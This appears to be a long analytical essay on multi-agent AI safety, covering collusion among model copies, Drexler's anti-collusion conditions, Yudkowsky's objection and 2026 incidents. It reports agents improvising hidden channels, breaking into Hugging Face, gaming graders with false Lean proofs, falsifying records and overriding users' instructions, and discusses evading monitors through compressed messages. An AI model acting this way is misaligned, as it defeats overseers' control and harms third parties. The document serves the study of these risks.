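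Similarity can also be a handicap, as Riedl's guessing game showed. Copies are better at tasks where everyone must take the same action, such as charging a high price, than at tasks that need a division of labour.

The evidence that copies share goals is much weaker. Two copies that set prices for competing companies have the same training but opposing instructions. They would need a shared goal that outweighs those instructions to collude because of it, and neither the matching letters nor the high prices establish that they have one. Coordination also doesn't seem to follow automatically from training. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, quotes Anthropic's view that neither greater intelligence nor the alignment of individual agents is enough to produce coordination.

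The convention and majority experiments can't show how much shared origin matters, because every population in them consisted of copies of one model. A better test would compare these populations with mixed ones under the same rules. It would also compare how copies behave when they know they are dealing with a copy and when they don't.

### Collusion among agents with a common task

Agents that work for the same employer on the same task have much less reason to collude than sellers in a market. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such agents form coalitions anyway. The agents divided up software jobs, scheduled hospital patients or arranged meetings, with instructions to maximise a joint score. All could talk in a public channel, and in the main test two agents chosen at random also had a private one. Their instructions presented the private channel just like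 the public one and did not hint that they should collude.

Nakamura and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rate the degree of collusion in the agents' messages from 0 to 5. To measure actions, they calculated each agent's *regret*, the extra reward it could have had by changing only its own choice. The *coalition advantage* is the average regret of the other agents minus that of the pair. For example, if the pair's average regret was 1 point and the others' was 4, the advantage would be 3.

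They ran 19 models ten times each with the private channel and ten times without it.

| Effect of the private channel | Average change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion rating of the messages | +0.51 | 0.35 to 0.71 |
| Coalition advantage | +0.31 | −0.52 to 1.19 |

The rating clearly rose, but the interval for the coalition advantage includes zero, so the private channel may not have changed what the agents did. The advantage increased for 11 of the 19 models, close to what chance would produce, and for 15 of them when the prompt told the pair to maximise its own combined reward.

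GPT-4.1 mini may be an exception. Across 50 runs per condition, the coalition advantage increased by an average of 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. Nakamura and colleagues picked this model for further testing because its first result was high, and they call the finding exploratory. They also observed that larger models tended to collude less in their actions than smaller ones.

Even the higher ratings may partly reflect ordinary teamwork. As an example of unprompted collusion, Nakamura and colleagues give a private message in which an agent claims a job that suits its skills and suggests that the two agents avoid doing the same work. A private channel also lets the pair communicate more, and the experiment can't separate the effect of extra communication from the effect of secrecy.

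Agents sometimes planned to collude but then chose actions that didn't benefit them. Nakamura and colleagues call this "collusion on paper". Someone who read only the messages would overestimate the harm in such cases. They could also underestimate it in other cases, because models can hide coordination in messages that look ordinary.

When the prompts did tell a coalition to do damage, its effect depended on the members' roles, which suggests that a coalition's permissions can matter more than its willingness to collude. In the hospital task, regret for the whole system was about 0.04 to 0.09 in normal operation, on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose to 0.16 to 0.3 when the coalition included the agent that controlled the shared supplies, but only to 0.07 to 0.2 when the coalition consisted of department agents.

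## Whether many limited systems are the safer design

Limited systems can combine their abilities and sometimes collude, but a group of them could still be safer than one agent that does the same work. Ngo (2020), in *AGIs as collectives*, compares a group of AI systems with a single system that can do as much high-level work, such as scientific research, as the whole group. The risk of collusion doesn't settle which is safer, because a single powerful agent has no need to collude.

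### Drexler's conditions for preventing collusion

Drexler's AI services work with bounded resources and in bounded time. Lee (2021) explains in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* that each may still be far better than any person at its own task. In his 2019 report, Drexler asked whether people could use such systems to solve safety problems without trusting any of them. The obvious method is to have them check one another, and the usual objection is that they would collude to deceive the people in charge. In 2022, Drexler listed conditions under which such collusion becomes fragile.

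Suppose a city has some AI systems write the control software for its water supply and others review it. The systems that write the software are trying to leave a back door in it, and they need the reviewing systems not to report it.

- **Many participants.** With one reviewer, the writers need one accomplice. With thirty, they need thirty.
- **Sensitivity to defectors.** If a single report stops the software from going into use, almost complete silence isn't enough.
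- **Diversity.** Reviewers with different training may not want what the writers want. A reviewer that earns its reward by finding flaws gains from exposing the back door.
- **Restricted communication.** If reviewers receive only the code, the writers can't easily propose a deal or agree on a signal.
- **Single decisions that others can't observe.** If the systems never deal with each other again, no one can punish a traitor or reward loyalty. Collusion between sellers depends on exactly this prospect of future rounds.
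- **No shared knowledge of the situation.** A reviewer that can't tell whether the back door is real or a test, or who else has seen it, can't count on the others' silence.

The first condition depends heavily on the second. A critic of Drexler's list pointed out that autocrats keep their inner circles small because a rebel in a larger circle can more easily find enough allies for a coup. Suppose each system would independently join a plot with probability 0.3. If the plot needs all ten members of a group, it succeeds about once in 170,000 times. If any five are enough, the chance is 15% in a group of ten and over 99.9% in a group of fifty. Adding reviewers therefore makes the city safer, but adding agents that can each open the valves does not.

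Diversity is hard to achieve. Copies of one model may make the same choices without agreeing to, and even different language models have learned from much of the same text. Drexler accepts that copies are a problem and says that designers must count them as a single source of information for some purposes. He adds that some restrictions work even on copies. Copies without a clock, for example, can't coordinate the timing of their actions. An auditor can also restart a copy from a saved state and question it repeatedly in different ways, so a lie has to hold up under every version of the question.

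Drexler thinks ordinary good engineering produces most of these conditions anyway, because developers who want reliable answers will use several different systems to propose solutions and others to criticise them. But OpenAI's many agents on the Navier–Stokes problem ran on one model and messaged one another for days, so apart from their number, they met few of Drexler's conditions.

### Setting bounds on each agent

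*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, a position paper by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, revives Drexler's idea for a time when many AI services are agents. It argues that developers should deliberately restrict each agent and connect them through interfaces that people can read. It sorts the possible restrictions by the part of the agent they affect.

| Part of the agent | Ways to bound it |
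|---|---|
| Perception | restricted access to data, filtered inputs |
| Action | fewer tools, permissions, fixed message formats |
| Memory | short context, limited capacity, forgetting |
| Picture of the world | simplified or compressed representations |
| Planning | training for near-term results only, a budget for planning |
| Goals | narrow tasks, penalties for large side effects |

A limit works only if it affects the part the agent relies on. Hyland and colleagues compare two chess programs, one that looks up positions in a stored table and one that calculates ahead. Extra computing time improves only the second program, so a limit on computing time would hardly restrain the first. Hyland and colleagues also leave open whether a developer can restrict one part, such as planning depth, without the agent compensating through another.

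Proponents argue that narrow agents are safer because they are easier to verify. An inspector can check each one against a short contract that states its permitted inputs, the tools it may call and the records it must keep. An operator can also log, interrupt or refuse each handoff between agents. For example, a company assistant should not combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted web pages and the ability to send messages outside the company in one agent. If three agents hold these separately, an attack has to pass through connections that the operator can watch.

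Hyland and colleagues use a chart to show how a group could be both capable and safe. Its axes are abilities such as coding and planning. Each agent covers an area, and the group covers the area that its members span. The group is never stronger on any axis than its strongest member, so it can stay inside a "safety boundary". But the chart leaves out the combinations in Spera's model, such as the clinic's leak. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that abilities may combine differently and that several limited resources may be enough to cause harm. The chart therefore illustrates what they hope to build but is not evidence that anyone can build it.

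An organiser also has to divide up the work, and it could become the single powerful agent the design was meant to avoid, as in a patchwork AGI. Hyland and colleagues propose using several organisers with narrow mandates, having them check one another, and referring critical decisions to people. This could work for routine jobs. For open-ended research, they concede that some tasks may need a general system, which they would allow where necessary rather than give every component broad abilities.

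### Governing interactions instead of a mind

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that a multi-agent system may turn out to be "a more governable substrate" than a single AGI. They reason that to align a single AGI, people must deal with an opaque process inside it, whereas agents in a network exchange messages, purchases and requests in the open, where people could regulate them.

The network adds a second layer that people can inspect, but each agent may still contain a large model that nobody fully understands. Tomašev and colleagues also describe how this layer could fail. Agents may outpace human reviewers. They may also learn where an alarm threshold lies and stay just below it, so monitors would have to keep their criteria hidden and change them. If a central body runs the monitoring, powerful people or the group of agents itself might take control of that body.

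Ngo had raised a similar hope in 2020. The members of a group must communicate in a standardised language, whereas the parts of a single AI may develop private ways of communicating. He suggested that reducing how much information members can exchange might make a group easier to understand. Donald Hobson replied that this could backfire. A tight limit forces agents to select what matters, but it also gives them a reason to compress their messages, and a perfectly compressed message looks like random noise to anyone who doesn't know how to decode it. Hyland and colleagues list the same difficulty among their open problems.

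Designers could restrict the form of messages as well as their length. A reviewer limited to sixteen fixed replies can send at most four bits of information per reply, and a person can read every reply. But if sender and receiver share a code, a thousand replies can carry 4,000 bits, enough for about 500 characters of ordinary text. A fixed list is therefore much safer for a single review than for a long collaboration.

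Ngo also argues that it is easier to improve how a group coordinates than how a mind works. A group's performance depends partly on its structure, such as who talks to whom and how members settle disagreements, and anyone who controls that structure can change it, including the group itself. A single system's modules are efficient but rigid because they were trained together and fit each other tightly. Hobson doubted this contrast because human brains are hard to modify for reasons that need not apply to AI. If Ngo is right, his point supports both sides of the safety debate, since an operator can quickly rearrange a group that misbehaves, but a group that controls its own structure can also quickly become better at acting together.

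Hyland and colleagues count people's long experience in governing firms, markets and other groups as an advantage. But that experience comes from groups whose members find it hard to conspire. Tomašev and colleagues observe that AI agents can communicate very quickly, may be copies of one model, and can all be in direct contact with a single coordinator. Institutions that depend on rivals distrusting one another may work much less well for such agents than for people.

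### Whether a group has less agency

Ngo expected a group to be less goal-directed than an equally intelligent single system, since its members' goals may conflict. But he also thought competition between members might push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour, much as competition between companies has made humans more dangerous to chimpanzees. If that happened, retraining the group could be difficult, because it is hard to tell which member deserves credit or blame for a joint result.

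Ngo reasoned that the main arguments for danger assume properties such as agency and unbounded goals, so a system with less of these is safer. The computer engineer Wei Dai questioned this because he thought that advanced AI could go wrong in many separate ways and that only a few specific designs would be safe, in which case making a system less agentic might not help. Ngo replied that most of those other dangers had not yet received enough scrutiny to justify much confidence in them. He thought that whether groups are safer depends mainly on how developers train the members.

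### The chance that nobody reports a plot

The arithmetic of repeated attempts also applies to reporting. If each of n systems would independently report a plot with probability q, the chance that all of them stay silent is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

Even unreliable informants are useful under this formula. If each system has a 10% chance of reporting a plot (q = 0.1), a plot among twenty systems has only a 12% chance of staying secret. Some agents acted as whistleblowers in a Google DeepMind experiment, so q need not be zero.

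Now suppose that in one case out of five something silences every system at once, perhaps a blind spot from their shared training or a line of reasoning that leads each of them to keep quiet. To leave each system's overall chance of reporting at 0.1, its chance in the remaining cases must be 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. The probability of silence is then

0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.125)ⁿ.

| Number of systems | Chance of silence if independent | Chance of silence with a common cause |
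|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 41% |
| 20 | 12% | 26% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 20.1% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 20.0% |

With a hundred systems, this dependence raises the chance that none reports from about 1 in 38,000 to 1 in 5. The correlation between any two systems' reports is only about 0.03 in this example, so a developer who compared systems in pairs might never notice the dependence. With stronger dependence, the chance that none reports is higher still. If the hundred systems are copies of five models, and copies always act alike, it is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

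Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal depends on agents failing independently, and that shared training data, common tools and imitation could all link those failures. In the example, a million more agents would leave the chance that nobody reports a plot at 20%, but one outside checker that is unaffected by the common cause and reports half of all plots would cut it to 10%.

Reporting also produces false alarms. If each of a hundred systems independently raises one on 1% of days, somebody has to investigate on about 63% of days. People who receive that many false alarms may start to ignore all reports, including true ones that could have stopped a plot.

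### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that mutual checking fails once the systems are capable enough. In a reply to Drexler, he imagined twenty systems much smarter than people, in a situation designed to make them betray one another. He saw "a certain hubris" in expecting betrayal if all twenty would do better by cooperating. The systems might find a strategy that the designers had missed. It could be as simple as each system estimating how likely the systems it might be dealing with are to cooperate, and cooperating if the estimate is high enough.

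For example, suppose a successful plot is worth 100 to each system, a failed plot is worth 0, and reporting a plot earns 20. Joining is then better than reporting if the probability that all the others stay silent is above 20/100, or 0.2. In a group of twenty, if each of the other 19 independently stays silent with probability 0.9, the probability that they all do is 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14, so reporting is better. If each stays silent with probability 0.95, the probability that they all do is about 0.38, so joining is better. Increasing the reward for reporting to 50 would raise the threshold to 0.5 and make reporting better again.

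When the systems can predict one another almost perfectly, all joining and all reporting are both Nash equilibria. Yudkowsky expects very capable systems to find the one they prefer. Drexler's conditions are meant to keep s low, or at least uncertain.

Yudkowsky's argument requires the systems to have goals that go beyond the question in front of them. It also requires a joint option that each prefers to mutual betrayal, which is a weak requirement. Suppose two systems each value control of the world at 1 and anything else at 0. If they betray each other and people shut both down, each gets 0. If they join forces against people and toss a coin for control, each has an expected value of 0.5. The coin toss would be no better than mutual betrayal only if each valued the other's victory at −1, which would make its expected value 0. Exactly opposed goals would therefore give at least one system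 a reason to defect, but Yudkowsky doubts that current training methods are precise enough to produce them.

Finally, the systems must be able to predict one another much better than people can predict them. This is why Yudkowsky expects them to make a deal that leaves people out. One participant in the discussion objected that people are possible partners too, and that systems which partly share human goals might side with people. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who understood the systems well enough to bargain with them could bargain with a single AI and wouldn't need a group. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because a system that already shares enough of people's goals might report a plot without any bargain.

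### Drexler's answer

Drexler replied that dismissing a promising approach "calls for something like a theorem", not general claims about smart entities. He cited the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2015 that the argument for robust collusion relied on many unstated assumptions. Yudkowsky didn't offer a proof. He granted that some possible set of twenty superintelligences would contain a traitor, but thought the harder question was which systems people could build with present methods.

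The two were partly arguing about different claims. Drexler wanted to refute the view that collusion is inevitable, so he needs only one arrangement in which collusion fails, and examples of arrangements that wouldn't prevent it don't count against him. But a developer choosing an arrangement needs to know how likely it is to prevent collusion, and showing that some safe design exists doesn't establish that.

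Drexler also rejected the picture of twenty minds. He treats intelligence as a property, like skill at prediction, that a system can have without having goals. His example was language models, which can simulate agents without being agents. This example was more persuasive before companies turned such models into agents. Even in the worst case, he argued, systems able to infer that others like them exist would also infer that different systems exist, including critics assigned to expose them, and would conclude that a plot was too risky.

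Yudkowsky saw a danger in the critics themselves, because systems that look for one another's deceptions must be good at reasoning about minds and deception, which are also the skills a plot requires. He thought it would be less dangerous, though still likely to end in disaster, to build one limited system that thinks only about a single engineering problem. An alarm would go off if it began to reason about minds, and the developers would abandon that line of research. He and Drexler both want to restrict what an AI thinks about, but they disagree on whether adding more AIs to watch it helps.

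He did accept that people might keep relatively weak systems from cooperating, but he asked what those systems could do to protect the world from stronger ones that someone else might build six months later. Drexler proposed using them to design and test defences, so that the world would be hard to attack by the time stronger systems arrived. This plan requires systems that are weak enough to control but capable enough to design effective defences, and enough time to build those defences.

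### The assumptions that separate the two sides

Part of the disagreement is about what capable systems will be like. If they only answer the questions they are given, they have no goal that collusion would serve, and Drexler's restrictions are an extra precaution. If they have lasting goals, the design's safety depends on whether their ability to predict one another grows faster than designers' ability to keep them different and poorly informed. Experiments can't yet settle this. The pricing results fit Drexler's list, since the sellers were few and interacted repeatedly, but the agents were much weaker than the systems Yudkowsky has in mind.

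The two sides also differ on how independent the systems would be. Drexler expects designers to create enough diversity that at least one system refuses to cooperate with the others. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the same reasoning leads every system to cooperate, and that shared reasoning acts like the common cause in the reporting example. If the systems are language models trained on similar data, a developer would have to demonstrate their independence and couldn't do so just by counting them.

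Drexler's conditions suit a laboratory or company that chooses every model, every connection and what each system knows. His case is convincing there as long as the systems are not far more capable than their overseers. On the open internet, no single designer can impose these conditions on all the agents, which come from many developers and can meet repeatedly, see what others do and exchange messages through any page they can edit.

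## What groups of AI agents did in 2026

Restricted communication, one of Drexler's conditions, can fail even inside a single company. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI meant to keep tens of thousands of agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found one another, and about 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face. Within the next two months, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published their own experiments with groups of agents.

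### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' messages and reasoning, which is the text a model writes for itself before it acts. OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August, the same day as theirs.

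OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can attack software through one specified weakness. A successful attack reveals a hidden string of characters, called a flag, which the agent submits as its answer. The instructions prohibited getting the flag any other way. But many tasks seem to have no permitted solution. The test's creators put the share at 30 to 40%, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

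About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models had reduced safeguards so that the test would measure their full ability.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed signs of other agents and left a message asking them for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on what had become a message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

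Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task. They didn't simply submit the flags, because they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and inferred that a scorer would read the record of each run and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such scorer, and the agents could have received perfect marks by submitting the flags they had. Their mistaken inference led to most of what followed, including the break-in.

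### How the agents divided the work

Each agent had a computation budget and had to stop when it ran out. About ten hours after the board began, a second agent joined the board with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent this successor a file of its notes. The successor reasoned that it should delegate and "not own everything", and then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents.

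It was an important organiser but didn't run the whole group. During its active periods it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Most of this work concerned ways to make a computed flag look legitimate. Other agents maintained shared tools, kept track of technical faults or answered questions.

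The agents also developed conventions, such as writing "HOLD" to ask others to leave something alone and "VETO" to block a plan. When a file that a team needed disappeared and the agent responsible for it didn't answer, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for a veto, and then put its own copy in place. The missing agent later returned and thanked it. Another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier proposal and went ahead when none arrived. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes. The first never received a message, but other agents adopted the later one. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, although at least one acted on a signature without checking it.

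Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached results that even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. For example, an agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it never learns how the scoring works. On the board, some agents arranged for information about the scorer to reach the others after they themselves had stopped. Testing the scorer this way could make an agent fail its own task, so recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One message told a volunteer to go ahead if it accepted "permadeath".

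The agents became interested in Hugging Face because they hoped to find records there of earlier ExploitGym runs. On 11 July, after one agent found a way in and another confirmed it, hundreds of agents dropped their other work. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in this period joined the attack. Several coordinators assigned agents to separate "lanes", and by the afternoon about 60% of the traffic on the board concerned Hugging Face. Early the next morning many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

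### What the agents gave as their reasons

Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
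| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents took part mainly to understand the scorer, and about 30% mainly to find solutions or other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mostly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI emphasizes the agents' attempts to cheat by finding solutions online. The two aims overlap, because a record of an earlier run might contain both solutions and information about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues also had no time to check in detail how the agents' reasons were labeled.

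Agents with unrelated tasks had a reason to work together, because a general way to satisfy the scorer would have helped every agent on the board that had an impossible task. A stolen solution to one task would have helped only the agents that had that task.

Many agents wrote that the attack went beyond what their task allowed. One of them carried on because the task was impossible and its peers were "doing it". Objections rarely changed what agents did, but one agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, which it regarded as manipulating a person to get access, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. Wijk and colleagues found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, but none in which an agent tried to. Some agents took their concerns to the message board instead, as if it were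 the proper authority. Each agent's chance of reporting was so close to zero that adding more agents would provide hardly any protection against a plot going unreported.

The evidence for the agents' reasons is weaker than the evidence for their numbers. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, though that model had itself taken part in the incident. They found that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They couldn't question the main research model, and at least 96 of the transcripts contain entries that agents had falsified, apparently only in small tests. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their text, though they say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions.

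### Whether the cooperation was spontaneous

OpenAI had trained the main research model for persistence and for collaboration among agents, but nobody told the agents to set up a message board, appoint coordinators or attack another company. In such training, a model can start a few helper agents, divide a task among them and exchange messages with them through an official tool. According to Understanding AI's summary of interviews with Noam Brown, OpenAI now sometimes trains models alongside other agents, gives them messaging tools and encourages them to reach objectives together. Brown called this behaviour very difficult to train. Earlier reasoning models had learned to work alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning.

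OpenAI thinks agents without the official tool built a substitute because the habit of communicating had generalised. When it reviewed past training, it found rare cases in which an agent had left notes in a shared place, often as a memory aid for itself. Other agents found the notes, inferred that they weren't alone and began to reply. Training then reinforced this behaviour. In one of the training runs behind the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing prohibited data, became much more common. Agents in training had already built a message board in May, after one of them couldn't open a file and left a note asking whether anyone else had it.

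It is therefore accurate to call the plan "spontaneous", but the word is misleading if it is also applied to the models' willingness to cooperate. The incident is poor evidence that any large set of language models would organise itself in this way, since OpenAI had worked hard to overcome its models' tendency to work alone. It is better evidence that training for approved teamwork can also produce teamwork that nobody approved. How much that training contributed here is uncertain, because the independent investigation did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI's explanation rests on its own review.

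Agents may also do this outside hacking tests. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that researchers found 18,000 posts on a German message board by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had used the board to communicate during a task that involved retrieving information from the web. Clark considers this incident less severe.

### Cheats and whistleblowers at Google DeepMind

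Google DeepMind gave its agents several communication channels and told them to collaborate, whereas OpenAI's agents had to improvise a channel. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind released *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* on 3 September. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, 100 agents received 71 mathematical statements to prove in Lean, a proof-checking language. The agents could post on a public board, send each other direct messages and read a shared library, to which the system added every proof that passed the grader. They were told not to cheat and that offenders would receive zero credit. Only the grader enforced this rule.

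According to the technology site tbreak, all the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same core prompt, but each was given a different mathematical persona. The grader checked that the wording of a theorem was unchanged and that the Lean file ran without errors, but it didn't check what the theorem meant.

In the first hour, the agents honestly solved 37 problems. An agent called prover-theta then discovered that it could make an unproven statement trivially true by redefining the symbols in the theorem. A student could do the same with a question about prime numbers by defining "prime" to mean "larger than one". The false proofs went into the same library as the genuine ones, and other agents looking there for useful techniques found the trick and copied it. Within 27 minutes, the grader had accepted solutions to all 34 remaining problems. The rules encouraged the agents to rush, because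 the first accepted proof closed a problem to everyone else.

| Group | Agents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | cheated and dismissed the rule |
| Converts | 5 | refused at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | refused to cheat and opposed those who did |
| Unaware | 62 | kept working on honest proofs |

Of the 38 agents that noticed the trick, 14 cheated and 24 opposed them. Those that switched to cheating mostly did so after watching others. One reasoned that the threat of zero credit "now appears to be a bluff", since nobody had lost any credit.

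Some agents opposed the trick without being instructed to, organising through the same channels that had spread it. The Next Web reports that an agent called prover-beta audited the library, worked out what had happened and warned three others by direct message. Another, prover-rho, confirmed on its own copy that the trick worked, declined to use it, posted a public warning, filed a bug report and quit. Others organised a boycott or demanded that the organisers cancel the cheats' credit and reopen the problems. None of this had any effect, because nobody read the complaints during the run and the agents could not remove false proofs or penalise anyone. tbreak quotes the researchers as calling this "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity".

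Paglieri and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't respond by cutting agents off from one another. In passages that The Indian Express quotes, they argue that agents without legitimate channels will set up hidden ones, so developers should offer attractive channels that people can monitor and audit. They also want agents to have a say in the rules, and they want penalties to rise with repeated offences. They take both ideas from Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources.

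Their result supports this advice only in part. Open channels let honest agents discover the fraud, but they also let it spread to the whole swarm in less than half an hour, and the fraud prevailed. The press accounts don't mention a comparison run with closed channels, so the claim that closing them would backfire is based on other incidents, mainly the one at Hugging Face. A person who read the complaints as they arrived and could pause the run might have helped more than any new rules among the agents.

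It is also unclear why almost a quarter of these DeepMind agents objected when hardly any of OpenAI's did. They had an official place to send complaints. Every false proof also took a problem away from the honest agents, whereas a successful cheat in ExploitGym would not have harmed the other agents. One of DeepMind's agents guessed that the organisers had planted the open problems as a test of honesty, and agents that suspect a test may behave better than they otherwise would. The two companies' models also had different training. The split into cheats, converts and whistleblowers recurred in independent runs, and it shows that copies of one model can take opposite sides when they have different personas and have read different messages.

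### Anthropic's experiments on teamwork, collusion and sabotage

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a series of experiments in which copies of its Claude models tended to be more alike. In one, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their part of a programming project the same name. In another, agents sharing a system with limited capacity each tried to get their jobs through by asking repeatedly. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. As in Johnson's experiments with scarce resources, the problem arose because many agents made the same sensible choice at once.

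Teams did better when their members could search in different places. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security weaknesses in 15 open-source software projects. Agents running on Claude Mythos Preview found 266 weaknesses using 27 million tokens, while separate agents without a forum found 21 using 6.5 million. The team found about three times as many weaknesses per token, but about half of its findings came from parts of the software that the separate agents had no instructions to search. Without those findings, the two methods were roughly equal. Only 12 weaknesses appeared in both sets, so the methods complemented each other.

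Agents did worse at work in which they depended on one another. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours, and the games were all bad. Agents running the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files and produced hundreds of conflicting changes that were never merged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided these conflicts mainly because their agents worked on different files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes accepted. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

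Groups also failed to use what their members knew. In another test, each of four agents had some facts that the whole group shared and some that no other agent had. The shared facts alone pointed to the wrong decision. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups running on other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

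Collusion took much less effort. In a pricing game, three to eight sellers were each instructed to maximise their own profit. Sellers with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, while those without any channel matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. These results fit the earlier experiments with pricing agents.

In one experiment, Anthropic tested agents that had no shared task. It gave three copies of the same model access to one program and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, the copies quickly began to treat the interference as deliberate, shutting down one another's work and locking one another out. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model and distinguished four outcomes: one agent won by force, all but one gave up, all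 agreed to a truce, or the conflict never ended.

With Mythos 5, 98% of the episodes ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or not at all. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually reached some settlement within two hours. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, however, one agent first locked the others out, then later reversed this and made peace. Anthropic warns that more capable models can also use force more quickly.

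A truce can be good or bad for the people who gave the instructions. In many cases the agents apologised, removed the harmful code and asked a person to decide. In several Mythos 5 episodes, though, they held a contest to see which language the program ran best in. The agent working in Rust, one of the three languages, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents abandoned their instructions without asking their users, whose decision it was.

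### Whose goal each group pursued

OpenAI's agents provide the strongest case for a group goal under the behavioural criterion for a collective agent. An observer who treated the message board as a single agent looking for a way to fool the scorer could have predicted much of what happened. The search continued as members came and went, new arrivals took up the most urgent work, and some agents ran experiments that could benefit only the others. In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?*, the safety researcher David Krueger compares a swarm to a colony of bees, which might be better viewed as one mind. Krueger's organisation campaigns for a moratorium on AI development.

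The events also fit a simpler explanation, in which many agents pursued similar tasks badly. Each had a problem it couldn't solve, had learned in training to persist, and could expect to benefit from a general cheat. A reader's comment on Cotra's personal essay for Planned Obsolescence suggests the system may just have been trying very hard to complete its task, using communication and deception because they helped. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, which fits either explanation.

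The apparent sacrifices are weaker evidence for a group goal than they look. Many volunteers had little budget left, or had already seen their flag and thought this disqualified them. One volunteer with a very large budget agreed only after others pressed it, reasoning that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". The agent that proposed the experiments on the scorer cancelled its own experiment because running it might have made the agent fail its task. Some agents did help with no benefit to themselves, so self-interest can't explain everything they did. Training to collaborate could explain this help without a group goal.

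Both explanations can be partly right, because the criterion doesn't require a group's goal to differ from its members' goals. For a few days, the board behaved somewhat like one agent whose goal came from a problem its members shared. Nobody has shown that it had a goal that would have outlasted that problem. Telling the agents how OpenAI really scored the tasks could have tested this. If they had then submitted their flags and stopped, their individual tasks would have been enough to explain their behavior. A separate group goal would be more plausible if they had kept collecting tools and access. This test is now hard to do because OpenAI stopped running the main model on 25 July.

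A badly checked task with a reward for speed explains well enough how the cheating agents in DeepMind's study behaved. One could also describe the whole swarm as a single agent that got 71 problems marked as solved as fast as possible, but that description predicts only the final score, not that 24 members would try to stop the process while 62 noticed nothing. The agents that cheated might still count as a smaller collective agent, since some of them shared templates for false proofs. But they also competed for each problem, and the trick spread mainly because agents copied it from the library.

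Anthropic's bug hunters shared a goal set by their prompt, and each colluding seller had its own reason to keep prices high. The three programmers began with incompatible goals, so the group had no goal. But by agreeing to the contest, they adopted a procedure that produced one group decision, even though it went against two members' instructions. This resembles the group judgments that List and Pettit describe. A single decision isn't enough to make the three a collective agent, but it shows how a group could start to form its own goals just by having a way to settle a dispute.

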